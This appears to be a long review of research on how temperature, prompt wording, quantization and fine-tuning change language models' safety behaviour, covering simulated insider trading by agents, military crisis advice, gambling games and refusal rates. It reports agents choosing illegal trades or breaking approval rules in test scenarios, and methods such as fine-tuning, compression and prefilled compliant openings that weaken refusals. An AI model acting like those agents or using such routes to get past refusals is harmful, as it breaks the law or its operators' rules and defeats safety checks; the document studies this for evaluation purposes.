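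Reasoning can reduce or increase the bias. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91-point difference by 70 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's 74-point difference by 31. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most thorough reasoning almost removed the preference for a position but left the preference for a word. GPT-5.4-mini's overall difference rose from 1 point without reasoning to 19 at low effort and 11 at high effort. At low effort, models often did not reason at all, and Claude Sonnet 5 skipped reasoning in 99.1% of answers. A study that compares "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" may therefore be comparing two nearly identical conditions, and readers can't tell unless it reports how much the model reasoned.

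Huang compared the effects of random sampling and wording by asking for each numerical rating in 24 forms, which varied the scale, wording and direction of the question, and repeating each form. In the median configuration, sampling noise accounted for 9.8% of the variance between forms, and the form of the question accounted for the other 90.2%. Even at T = 1, 40% of the repeated questions got the same rating every time. Repeating a question would therefore have revealed little about how unstable these judgements were, and averaging the repeats would not have corrected for the wording.

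Huang asked 21 of the configurations to say in their own words what they would do, so they did not have to choose between fixed options. Two judge models then recorded the decision in each answer. The judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers and never recorded opposite decisions for the same answer. The decisions agreed well with the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

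## Simulated decisions involving crime, risk and war

An AI agent is a model that can act through software, for example by sending emails, buying shares or shutting a valve. Researchers test agents in simulations and count how often they choose an illegal or risky action. These tests resemble the two-outcome case because a single command usually settles the outcome. They differ in that the model first reads a long scripted history and may write several sentences before it acts, so sampling can affect more than the final choice.

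### Insider trading at eleven temperatures

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how temperature affects the rate of insider trading in a scenario from earlier work by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. The model plays a stock-trading agent under pressure to perform. It exchanges messages with a manager and trades through software tools. It then learns non-public information about a company. Trading the company's shares on that information would be illegal and counts as a violation.

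The researchers tested seven models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They switched off top-p truncation and ran each model 300 times at each temperature, for a total of 23,100 runs.

| Model | Violation rate between T = 0 and T = 1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Between 59% and 76%, falling slightly as temperature rises |
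| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 upwards |

Their discussion of these patterns leaves out the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B.

DeepSeek's 48-point rise is far larger than the changes of up to 5 points that Xie and colleagues found between greedy decoding and T = 0.7. One reason is that Xie and colleagues averaged over 440 instructions, most of which a model may consistently refuse or consistently answer. The insider-trading test uses a single prompt, so if that prompt is borderline for a model, the effect isn't averaged with smaller ones. The result shows how much temperature can matter in one situation, but not how much it matters on average. A tester who ran the scenario only at T = 0 would have seen DeepSeek break the law in about one run in 19, while a company using the model at T = 0.6 would have seen it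 do so in more than half of runs.

Qwen3's curve is close to what a single borderline choice between two outcomes would produce. A rate of 30% at T = 0.7 corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.6, which predicts 12% at T = 0.3 and 36% at T = 1. Qwen3 had completed more than half of its rise by T = 0.3, so its rate was at least 16% at that point, and it then levelled off near 30%. It therefore rose and flattened slightly earlier than the two-outcome model predicts.

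Mistral's rate changes in the direction predicted for cases where the illegal trade is the more likely choice, but by less than predicted. If the decision were a single sampled choice with a 59% chance of the illegal trade at T = 1, that chance would be 67% at T = 0.5 and 97% at T = 0.1. Mistral's rate never exceeded 76%, even at T = 0, where greedy decoding should produce the same decision every time.

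The flat line for GPT-5 may not show how the model responds to temperature. OpenAI's interface fixed the temperature of some earlier reasoning models, and Libert and colleagues do not explain how they varied it for GPT-5. If the interface ignored the setting, all eleven points would come from the same temperature.

### Why one choice cannot explain DeepSeek's curve

DeepSeek's measured violation rate rose above 50% and fell after T = 0.6. Neither would be expected if the model simply chose between trading and not trading, because the rate would then start near 0% and rise steadily without crossing 50%. The crossing alone could be chance, since a rate of 53.3% from 300 runs has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points. A small fall would also be weak evidence, because repeated sets of 300 runs at one temperature differed by 3 to 10 points.

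The text that the model writes before acting could produce such a curve, as in the earlier example of a sampled verdict. DeepSeek might sometimes begin by discussing the manager's demands and sometimes the law.

The number of available actions could also produce it. The agent can leave the shares alone, place the illegal trade in several ways, or do something unrelated, such as looking up another company. Suppose it has one way to decline, with a logit of 0.8; five ways to begin the illegal trade, each with a logit of 0; and 80 unrelated actions, each with a logit of −3.

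| T | Declines | Illegal trade | Unrelated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 54% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 36% |

Declining is the most likely single action at every temperature, so greedy decoding always picks it. As the temperature rises, the distribution flattens and the five ways of trading become more likely in total than declining. Above T = 0.6, the unrelated actions take probability from both, and the violation rate falls. This fall does not mean that the agent in this example becomes more law-abiding, because it also declines less often as the temperature rises.

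These logits are invented, and Libert and colleagues report only the violation rate. Counting what DeepSeek did in the remaining runs would help to tell the explanations apart. If unrelated actions became more common above T = 0.6, the number of options would be the more likely cause.

### Temperature compared with rewording

Libert and colleagues then held temperature at 0.7 and varied the scenario's surface details, keeping the decision and its trade-offs the same. They renamed the AI system, its company, its manager, the traded stock and the software tools, changed the formatting, and reworded the messages. One further set of versions combined new tool names with new wording, and another combined all the changes. They again ran each version 300 times, and the reported totals imply 30 versions per model.

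The table compares the spread, which is the highest violation rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Model | Spread across temperatures | Spread across rewordings at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not discussed | 88.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 17 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 48 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | About 28 | 48.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About 0 | 0 |

Rewording had a larger effect than temperature in Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen3, the three models that broke the law in both experiments and have results for each. The comparison slightly favours rewording, because the highest and lowest of 30 results tend to be further apart than the highest and lowest of 11, but this advantage is much too small to explain the gap. If the true rate were 50% in every condition, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 12 points across the 30 versions and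 9 points across the 11 temperatures.

The effect grew with the amount of text that changed. Libert and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, averaged over the four models that sometimes broke the law. Cramér's V is 0 when the version has no bearing on the outcome and 1 when it fully determines it. Renaming the stock, the tools, the AI system or the manager gave values between 0.11 and 0.16. Changing the formatting or the company's name, which also appears in email addresses, gave 0.20 to 0.25. Every change that included rewording the messages gave more than 0.53.

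Small changes could still have extreme effects in a single model. Llama 3.3 committed no violations under some company names, but its violation rate reached 88.7% in other versions of the scenario. A developer who tested only one of the harmless names would not have seen the problem.

The two-outcome model may explain why rewording can have a larger effect than temperature. In a single two-way choice, temperature can change the probability of either option by at most 50 percentage points. Rewording changes the logits themselves, so it can switch the higher logit from obeying the law to breaking it and shift the rate by almost 100 points.

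Lowering the temperature can enlarge the effect of rewording, as the formula for yes-no bias also predicts. Suppose the gap is 0.28 in favour of declining in one version of a prompt and 0.28 in favour of trading in another. At T = 0.7 the violation rates are 40% and 60%, a difference of 20 points. At T = 0.2 they are 20% and 80%, and under greedy decoding they are 0% and 100%.

### The models that never broke the law

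Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS committed no violations in 27,000 runs of the reworded scenario. They may reliably reject insider trading however the situation looks. Libert and colleagues point out that training may instead have taught them to recognise this published scenario. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because every rewording keeps the scenario's structure.

For this reason, the main part of their study uses three new dilemmas without a published answer:

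- An agent that monitors an industrial site detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
- A support agent has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial service has to decide whether to answer a customer's question about data policies directly or send a link, as its employer prefers.

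Each dilemma has five wordings at each of five levels of stakes. In the second dilemma, for example, the price rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The researchers ran every combination 100 times on nine models at T = 0.7 and recorded how often the agent took the action in question.

At the most severe level of stakes, rewording alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 points and GPT-5.4's by 97. These were the two largest spreads among the nine models, and each of the two companies had also made an earlier model that scored zero on insider trading. Mistral Large had the smallest spread, at 46 points. The comparison is good evidence that a steady score on one well-known test is a poor guide to how a company's models behave in unfamiliar situations. It does not prove that the earlier models had recognised the published scenario, because the models compared here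 are newer and both courses of action in these dilemmas are defensible, whereas insider trading is a crime.

Libert and colleagues did not repeat these dilemmas at other temperatures. In the data-policy dilemma, six of the nine models answered directly in roughly half their runs, so their choice was borderline. Greedy decoding would make each prompt's outcome more repeatable, but the five wordings could still lead to opposite decisions.

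### Military advice in a simulated crisis

The findings of an older military simulation study seem to conflict with this on the size of the two effects. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models of the time a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Chinese vessels manoeuvre dangerously close to an American naval force and fire on a helicopter without hurting anyone. The model acts as an adviser to the American president and writes a short paragraph of recommendations.

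Earlier war games had made models choose from a list of actions, which is easy to score. Free text required another measure, so Shrivastava and colleagues calculated how much the replies differed from one another:

`inconsistency = average of 1 − B(a_i, a_j) over all pairs of replies`

Here a_i and a_j are two replies, and B is BERTScore, a measure of similarity. A small language model converts every token in both replies into a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The software then matches each token with the most similar token in the other reply and combines the similarities into one score. Inconsistency is 0 for two identical replies and about 1 for two unrelated ones. Each experiment used 20 replies, which form 190 pairs.

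To interpret the score, the researchers altered a set of ordinary answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two replies differ in meaning.

All five models gave clearly inconsistent advice at T = 1. GPT-4 had the highest inconsistency scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini had the lowest. In one pair of replies from GPT-4o mini, the first called for an overwhelming naval presence, and the second called for moving the ships further from the conflict zone. Replacing country names with colours made little difference in most models. The replies became more similar when the scenario continued with an American destroyer killing Chinese fishermen, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer sensible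 responses.

Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the first scenario at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 on the four OpenAI models. Inconsistency rose steadily with temperature, and even at T = 0.2 it was higher than they would expect from replies that meant the same thing.

They then switched to greedy decoding and changed the prompt in two ways. To test simple rewordings, they wrote two alternatives to every bullet point and mixed the versions at random to make 20 prompts. The resulting inconsistency was about the same as at T = 0.2 for three models, and lower than at T = 0.2 for GPT-4.

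The larger changes combined five international crises, two roles for the model and two countries to advise, again making 20 prompts. For example, the model might advise Greece in a dispute with Turkey, or act as an automated decision-maker whose orders are final. The researchers replaced country names with neutral labels before comparing the replies. These changes produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at T = 0.6 to 0.8 for three models, and at about T = 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

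Shrivastava and colleagues state in their abstract that, in most of the models, switching between equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. Their detailed results support this for simple rewordings only at temperatures below about 0.2. At higher temperatures, the claim holds only if prompts about a different crisis, role or country count as equivalent. That assumption is hard to accept, because good advice for one country in one crisis may be bad advice for its opponent or in another crisis. The researchers list it among their study's limitations.

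### Why the two studies rank temperature and rewording differently

Simple rewording affected insider trading more than temperature did, but it affected military advice less than most temperature settings did. The studies used different models and situations, but the difference in how they measured these effects could be enough on its own to reverse the ranking.

A text score changes with every difference in content or phrasing, whether or not it affects the decision. For example, Shrivastava and colleagues print two replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo that both recommend calming the situation through direct contact with the other side while protecting naval personnel. The pair scores 0.39, slightly above the average for answers whose meaning the researchers had deliberately changed. Sampling at a high temperature varies the wording throughout a reply, so it raises the score even when the advice stays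 much the same. A violation rate records only whether the agent acted.

Suppose a model must advise a navy to hold fire or open fire, and opening fire counts as a violation. In the first experiment, the researchers sample 20 replies to one prompt at a high temperature. All 20 advise holding fire but in different words, so every pair scores 0.40. In the second experiment, they collect one greedy reply to each of 20 rewordings of the prompt. Ten replies advise holding fire and ten advise opening fire, but they are otherwise identical, so a pair with opposite advice scores 0.10 and a pair with the same advice scores 0.

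| Experiment | Text score | Lowest and highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, high temperature | 0.40 | 0% and 0% |
| Twenty rewordings, greedy decoding | 0.05 | 0% and 100% |

Temperature affects the text score nearly eight times as much as rewording does. However, it has no effect on the violation rate, while rewording has the largest effect possible on that measure.

How each study summarises its results also matters. Libert and colleagues compare the two most extreme conditions, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues average over all pairs. If just one of 20 rewordings reversed the decision, the spread between the extremes would be 100 points, but only 19 of the 190 pairs would disagree.

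The spread in violation rates shows how far a setting moves the average, but not how consistent the model is. A model that broke the law in half of its runs at every temperature would have a spread of zero. Neither measure is enough to show whether an adviser might recommend war unless it comes with a record of what each reply recommended and how often.

### Economic games

Economic games give simpler evidence about decisions under risk, because the rules define the possible choices and payoffs. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) tested three early OpenAI models on a choice between two slot machines. One machine pays more on average, but the payouts vary. The prompt gives the results of four earlier plays, and the model then chooses either once or six times. The researchers measured regret, the reward from the better machine minus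 the reward the model received.

When the models had only one choice to make, regret was lowest at T = 0 for all three. With six choices, higher temperatures led to worse decisions at first, but regret then fell faster. A random choice can lose money but still reveal which machine is better. Loya and colleagues report that the prompt mattered more than temperature. Asking a model to reason before choosing reduced its regret, while a prompt that mentioned step-by-step thinking but required an immediate choice increased it.

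In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) later had ten copies of GPT-3.5 play eight games at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature had negligible effects in most of the games. The exception was a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The best strategy is for everyone to pick 0. The score rose from 48.0 at T = 0 to 65.4 at T = 1, which means that the average number picked fell from about 52 to 35.

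This is probably because the players were identical. If ten copies of a model all pick 50 under greedy decoding, they are equally close to the target of 33, so they all win and have no reason to change. With sampling, their numbers differ and the lower ones win, which the players can learn from over the 20 rounds. Temperature may therefore have affected what the players could observe more than how well each one reasoned.

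In some games, four rewordings of the rules affected scores more than temperature did. On Huang and colleagues' measure of variation, the overall score varied by 3.4 across temperatures, while scores in three games varied by 11.5, 14.7 and 23.7 across wordings. These figures are not fully comparable, because an average over eight games is more stable than the score in one.

These scores also measure strategic skill rather than good behaviour. In the game with the largest variation, diners split a bill equally, and a player scores higher by ordering the expensive dish at the others' expense. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step raised its score in this game by 78.5 points out of 100.

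Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, included newer models and found that temperature had little effect in three games. One was again the game about two-thirds of the average, but their main version had a single round, so the players had no earlier results to learn from. This could explain why temperature mattered less than in the test by Huang and colleagues. Kader and Lee also tested only a narrow range, from T = 0.25 to T = 0.75, and the comparison probably doesn't cover o1-preview, one of the six models, because its temperature was fixed.

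Models that reason before answering planned, on average, at least one or two steps further ahead in this game than other models. This difference was much clearer than the difference between temperatures. A player who thinks one step ahead expects the other players to average 50 and picks 33. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects them to pick 33 and picks 22.

Foster uses a wider range of temperatures in games where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by choosing differently. Any predictable player loses money to an observant opponent, so both should choose at random with certain probabilities. The right probability is always one half for the first player, but for the second it depends on the first player's prize and can be as low as one in eight.

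When the three open models answered without reasoning, higher temperatures moved their probability of choosing each option towards one half. This brings the first player closer to the right strategy but can take the second player further from it.

In one of Foster's simpler tasks, temperature had no visible effect on Gemma 4. He told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 10%, and the other letter the rest of the time. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 picked the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, 3,840 at each of six temperatures. Even at the highest temperature, its chance of picking the less likely letter was therefore almost certainly below 0.1%. Gemma 4 seems to have treated the instruction as a question about which letter was more likely. Sampling cannot produce the requested randomness when one first token has almost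 all the probability. Higher temperatures did make Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but none of the three open models reliably matched the stated probabilities at any temperature.

### Gambling

In research on gambling, the rules of the bet and the wording of the prompt have had very large effects. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 dollars and a slot machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake. A player loses 10% of every bet on average, so the best decision is to stop at once. Their main experiments vary the model's freedom and the instructions in the prompt, but not the temperature.

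With a fixed stake of 10 dollars, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could bet between 5 and 100 dollars, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

The main cause of bankruptcy seems to be the freedom to change the stake after a loss. In a separate test, Llama went bankrupt 5% of the time when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and 85% of the time when it could choose again each round under the same limit. In an investment game, a prompt that asked the models to set their own goals raised the average bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%.

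Temperature could matter more in such games than in a single decision, because the model chooses again every round. Llama played about 16 rounds when it could change its bet. If sampling raised its chance of betting everything from 1% to 3% per round, its chance of doing so at least once in 16 rounds would rise from 15% to 39%.

A higher temperature could also reduce bankruptcies if the most likely choice in each round is the harmful one. A model that always continues under greedy decoding would keep playing until it ran out of money or reached the end of the game. If sampling gave it a 5% chance of stopping in each round, it would stop within 16 rounds in 56% of games, provided it didn't run out of money first.

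## Experiments that vary temperature together with compression and fine-tuning

Libert and colleagues varied temperature and wording in separate experiments, so their results cannot show whether temperature would have mattered more under a different wording. To find out, researchers have to test combinations of the two in one experiment.

Some experiments vary temperature together with compression and fine-tuning, two changes that people often make to open models after safety training. Unlike temperature, both change the model itself. Compression stores the model less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning trains it further on new examples, such as ones from a company's own field.

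### How to compare the sizes of several influences

An experiment with a factorial design tests every combination of its settings, so two models and two temperatures give four combinations. The rates of harmful answers in this table are invented.

| Invented example 1 | T = 0 | T = 1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| Model B | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Average | 31% | 31% | 0 |

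The main effect of temperature is the change in the average over all models, which is zero here. The main effect of the model is the difference between the two models' own averages, 3% and 59%, or 56 points. The zero would mislead a company that uses model A, because model A's rate of harmful answers doubled. The two-outcome model predicts opposite changes like these.

An interaction means that the effect of one setting depends on another. Its size is the difference between the two models' changes, which here is 2 − (−2) = 4 points. The interaction is much larger in the next table, whose numbers are also invented.

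| Invented example 2 | T = 0 | T = 1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 53% | +48 |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 2.5% | 26.5% | +24 |

The main effect of temperature is now 24 points, which does not match its effect on either model. The interaction is 48 points, so whether a higher temperature is safe depends on the model.

Researchers often summarise such tables as shares of variance. In the first example, the four rates average 31%. Their squared distances from that average are 841, 729, 841 and 729, which sum to 3,140. If each rate equalled its model's average, every distance would be 28 and the squares would sum to 4 × 784, or 3,136. The choice of model therefore accounts for 99.9% of the variance, temperature for none and the interaction between them for 0.1%. In the second example, the choice of model accounts for 42%, temperature for 29% and the interaction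 for 29%.

These shares depend heavily on which models the researchers include. If model B went from 10% to 8% instead of from 60% to 58%, the interaction's share would rise from 0.1% to 10%, even though temperature would change each rate by the same number of points as before. Using real data, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of how to compare models' safety scores, attributes a share of 0.52 to the model when the set of models includes versions with their refusals removed, and 0.86 when it includes only safety-trained ones.

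That figure is a partial share, which leaves the other factors out of the total:

`partial share = variance from the factor/(variance from the factor + unexplained variance)`

*SHARP* (2026) scores social harm in models' replies. The model accounts for 13.9% of the variance in those scores and the prompt for 25.8%. The partial shares for the same data are 18.8% and 30.0%, so comparing a share from one study with a partial share from another can give the wrong ranking.

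Random variation between replies also lowers a partial share. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), a finance study, gives the prompt a partial share of about 0.87 for a GPT model and 0.40 for a Llama model. It warns against comparing the two figures, because Llama's results varied four to seven times as much within the same condition. A higher temperature would have a similar effect. Suppose rewording contributes a variance of 100 at each of two temperatures, while repeated sampling contributes 25 at the lower temperature and 100 at the higher one. Rewording's share then falls from 80% to 50%, though its absolute contribution is the same.

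*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts, their wordings and repeated runs as random samples, so their chance variation averages out as the samples grow. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed decisions, so more data does not average out their effects. Even a test with a million prompts at T = 0 provides little evidence about behaviour at T = 1. For safety, separate rates in percentage points for each model and temperature are therefore more useful than any single share.

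### How quantization changes a model

The usual form of compression is quantization. A full-precision model typically stores each parameter in 16 bits, which allow about 65,000 values. Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest value on a shorter list, which has 256 values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Suppose a group of parameters ranges from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.05 apart, so the software stores 0.12 as 0.10, a rounding error of −0.02. The 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter as much memory as the 16-bit original.

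Rounding errors from compression change the logits and can change their ranking, whereas temperature never changes the ranking. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that, given the same preceding text, an original model and its compressed copy therefore disagree about the most probable next token in the same places at every temperature.

The two-outcome model shows how the two changes might combine. The table gives the compliance rate before and after compression, assuming that rounding lowers the gap in favour of refusal by 0.5.

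| Gap before and after | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then −0.2 (borderline) | 0%, then 100% | 43%, then 55% | 46%, then 52% |
| 4, then 3.5 (firm refusal) | 0%, then 0% | 1.8%, then 2.9% | 11.9%, then 14.8% |

A higher temperature reduces the effect of compression on the borderline request and increases it on the firm refusal, so it could either reduce or increase the effect over a whole test.

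### Nine models, three precisions and six temperatures

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They report results for 161 of the 162 possible combinations, with about 2,000 responses per combination and about 322,000 in total. A panel of six models judged whether each response was harmful.

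Compression to 4 bits left the rate of harmful responses the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest safety at full precision, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The effect of compression therefore depended on the model, and an average over all nine would have hidden most of that variation.

Temperature mainly affected consistency. Among the vulnerable models, the flip rate reached a maximum of 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average rate of harmful responses changed only modestly. A low average rate can produce a flip rate this high. For example, if a model complied with each request 14% of the time, five runs would give a flip rate of about 53%. The 53.0% figure can be compared with Larsen's flip rates only if both tests used the same number of runs and the same labels.

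To check whether the two changes make each other worse, Prasad and Pal calculated a Compound Degradation Index. The index is negative when the combination does less damage than the two separate effects added together, and positive when it does more. Suppose a model's harmful rate is 10%, compression alone raises it to 20%, and T = 1 alone raises it to 15%. If the effects added up, both changes together would give 25%, so a measured rate of 22% would make the index negative and 30% would make it positive.

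The index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate effects and never much larger. Some shortfall is likely in any such test, because sampling at T = 1 can't add a failure on a request that the compressed model already answers under greedy decoding. A combination with a negative index can still be worse than either change alone, as with the 22% in the example.

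Prasad and Pal made the 8-bit copies with GPTQ and the 4-bit copies with AWQ. Both methods use sample text to choose the rounded values, but they choose them differently. A difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit results could therefore come from the method rather than the precision.

### Compression that does weaken refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) seriously challenges the finding that 4-bit compression is usually neutral. The study compared 51 versions of six small models with the decoding settings fixed. Seven of the 11 versions compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ had refusal rates for harmful requests that fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points, while their text quality stayed level or improved. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 61.8 points with AWQ and 68.2 with GPTQ. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, changed the judged refusal rate by at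 most 2.7 points in any of the six models.

Prasad and Pal also used AWQ, so the outcome can't be predicted from the compression method alone. The studies used different models and measures, and either difference could explain part of the disagreement. Compression can also affect refusals without changing the model's parameters. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the stored computations that a model reuses while it writes. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of how well it predicts text worsened by only 3%.

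Like temperature, compression can change many individual answers without changing the average. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 compressed models for social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score, mainly where the original model was uncertain. Counting changed answers therefore doesn't show whether compression has made a model less safe.

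### Fine-tuning at two temperatures

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary questions and answers. They used two public collections, Dolly and Alpaca, each cut to 14,624 examples with no questions about safety. Each training run made five passes through its examples, and the researchers saved the model after every pass. They repeated each run with five seeds, which controlled the randomness in training, not the sampling of replies.

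They then tested every saved model at T = 0 and T = 0.7 on the 440 unsafe instructions that Xie and colleagues had used, and measured the compliance rate.

For the Llama-based models, the average score was slightly higher at T = 0.7 in every case, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. For the Mistral-based models, temperature had no discernible effect.

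Fraser and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.7 and min-p at 0.1. Under this min-p setting, the model can never begin with compliance if a refusal opening is more than ten times as likely as any compliant one. Sampling at T = 0.7 without this truncation could therefore have had a larger effect.

Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for every combination of model and collection. After four passes through Dolly, the five Llama models scored between 73% and 82% at T = 0.7. This 9-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring seeds is larger than any difference Xie and colleagues found between greedy decoding and T = 0.7 on the same instructions. Random sampling alone would have spread the scores of five identical models by no more than about 5 points on average. However, the 9-point gap is the largest the researchers observed, so it overstates how much the training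 seed usually matters.

Training on harmful examples has a far larger effect than changing the temperature. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training cut the share of unsafe instructions that Llama 2 chat models refused from 100% to about 1%. None of the temperature sweeps on harmful requests changed an average rate by that much.

To test whether the training process alone explained why harmless examples weakened refusals, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the same questions and then trained it on those. The harmful scores were much lower than after training on the human-written answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was safer than before training. Both the main experiment and this control loaded the model at 4 bits for training, so compression is unlikely to explain the main result. The new content or style of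 the human answers is the more likely cause.

When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test five times on the same model at T = 0.7, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before it. This makes an average-sized effect of temperature harder to detect in a fine-tuned model, and a single test run less reliable.

The scores do not measure how much harm the answers would do. When asked for insults about a relative's politics, one fine-tuned Llama model gave a vague remark about the economy. The judge counted this as compliance, although a separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave it 0.04. A fine-tuned Mistral model listed actual insults and scored 0.90 on the toxicity scale.

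The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on who controls the process. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface, and the resulting model was less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or use. If so, the result is encouraging for users but doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) ranks several influences on the safety of small open models by the size of their effect. Safety defences added by fine-tuning had the largest effect, followed by model size, quantization and then sampling. This order depends on which versions of each change the researchers tried, and the experiment predates current models.

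### Separating compression from random disturbance

If a compressed model refuses less often, the cause could be the particular pattern of its rounding errors, or refusals could be so fragile that any disturbance of that size would weaken them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations, using greedy decoding and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

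Kaya first measured how much labels change when nothing important has changed. An 8-bit copy predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, yet its labels differed from the original's on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the harmful rate moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. He therefore ignored the number of changed labels and checked whether more changed in one direction than the other.

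Two models passed that test at 4 bits, in opposite directions:

- Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% on 562 requests. Of the 101 prompts whose label changed, 68 became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful. Without a real effect, the split should have been roughly even.
- Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant when it opened its own replies to 400 prompts written to get past a refusal. The rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 changes towards refusal and 13 towards compliance.

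Kaya then built copies of each model with artificial errors of the same size as the 4-bit model's rounding errors. If W is the original parameters and E is the rounding errors, the 4-bit model is W + E. The mirror version, W − E, reverses the sign of every error. Three other versions shuffle the errors within small groups of parameters, and three replace them with random noise. He also scaled the true errors to half and twice their size.

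| Errors added to the original | Qwen2.5-3B, change in points | Llama-3.2-3B, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| True 4-bit errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror version | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the true errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the true errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Shuffled and random errors of the same size had, on average, almost no effect on how harmful Qwen2.5-3B was. The effect of the true errors grew with their size and seemed to reverse when their sign was flipped, although neither sign-flipped result is significant on its own. Together, these results are good evidence that the particular pattern of rounding mattered, not just the size of the disturbance.

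The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Its three shuffled versions changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of about half the true effect, while the three versions with random noise changed it by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the individual errors, so part of the effect may come from those sizes rather than from where the errors fall. Six versions per model are too few to settle this.

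The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of an attack (15.2% compared with 9.5%), so its lower compliance was not a clear gain in safety either.

Two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently because each has its own errors. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's change but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model. This may explain why Kadadekar and Prasad and Pal disagree. It also means a company has to test the copy it will use.

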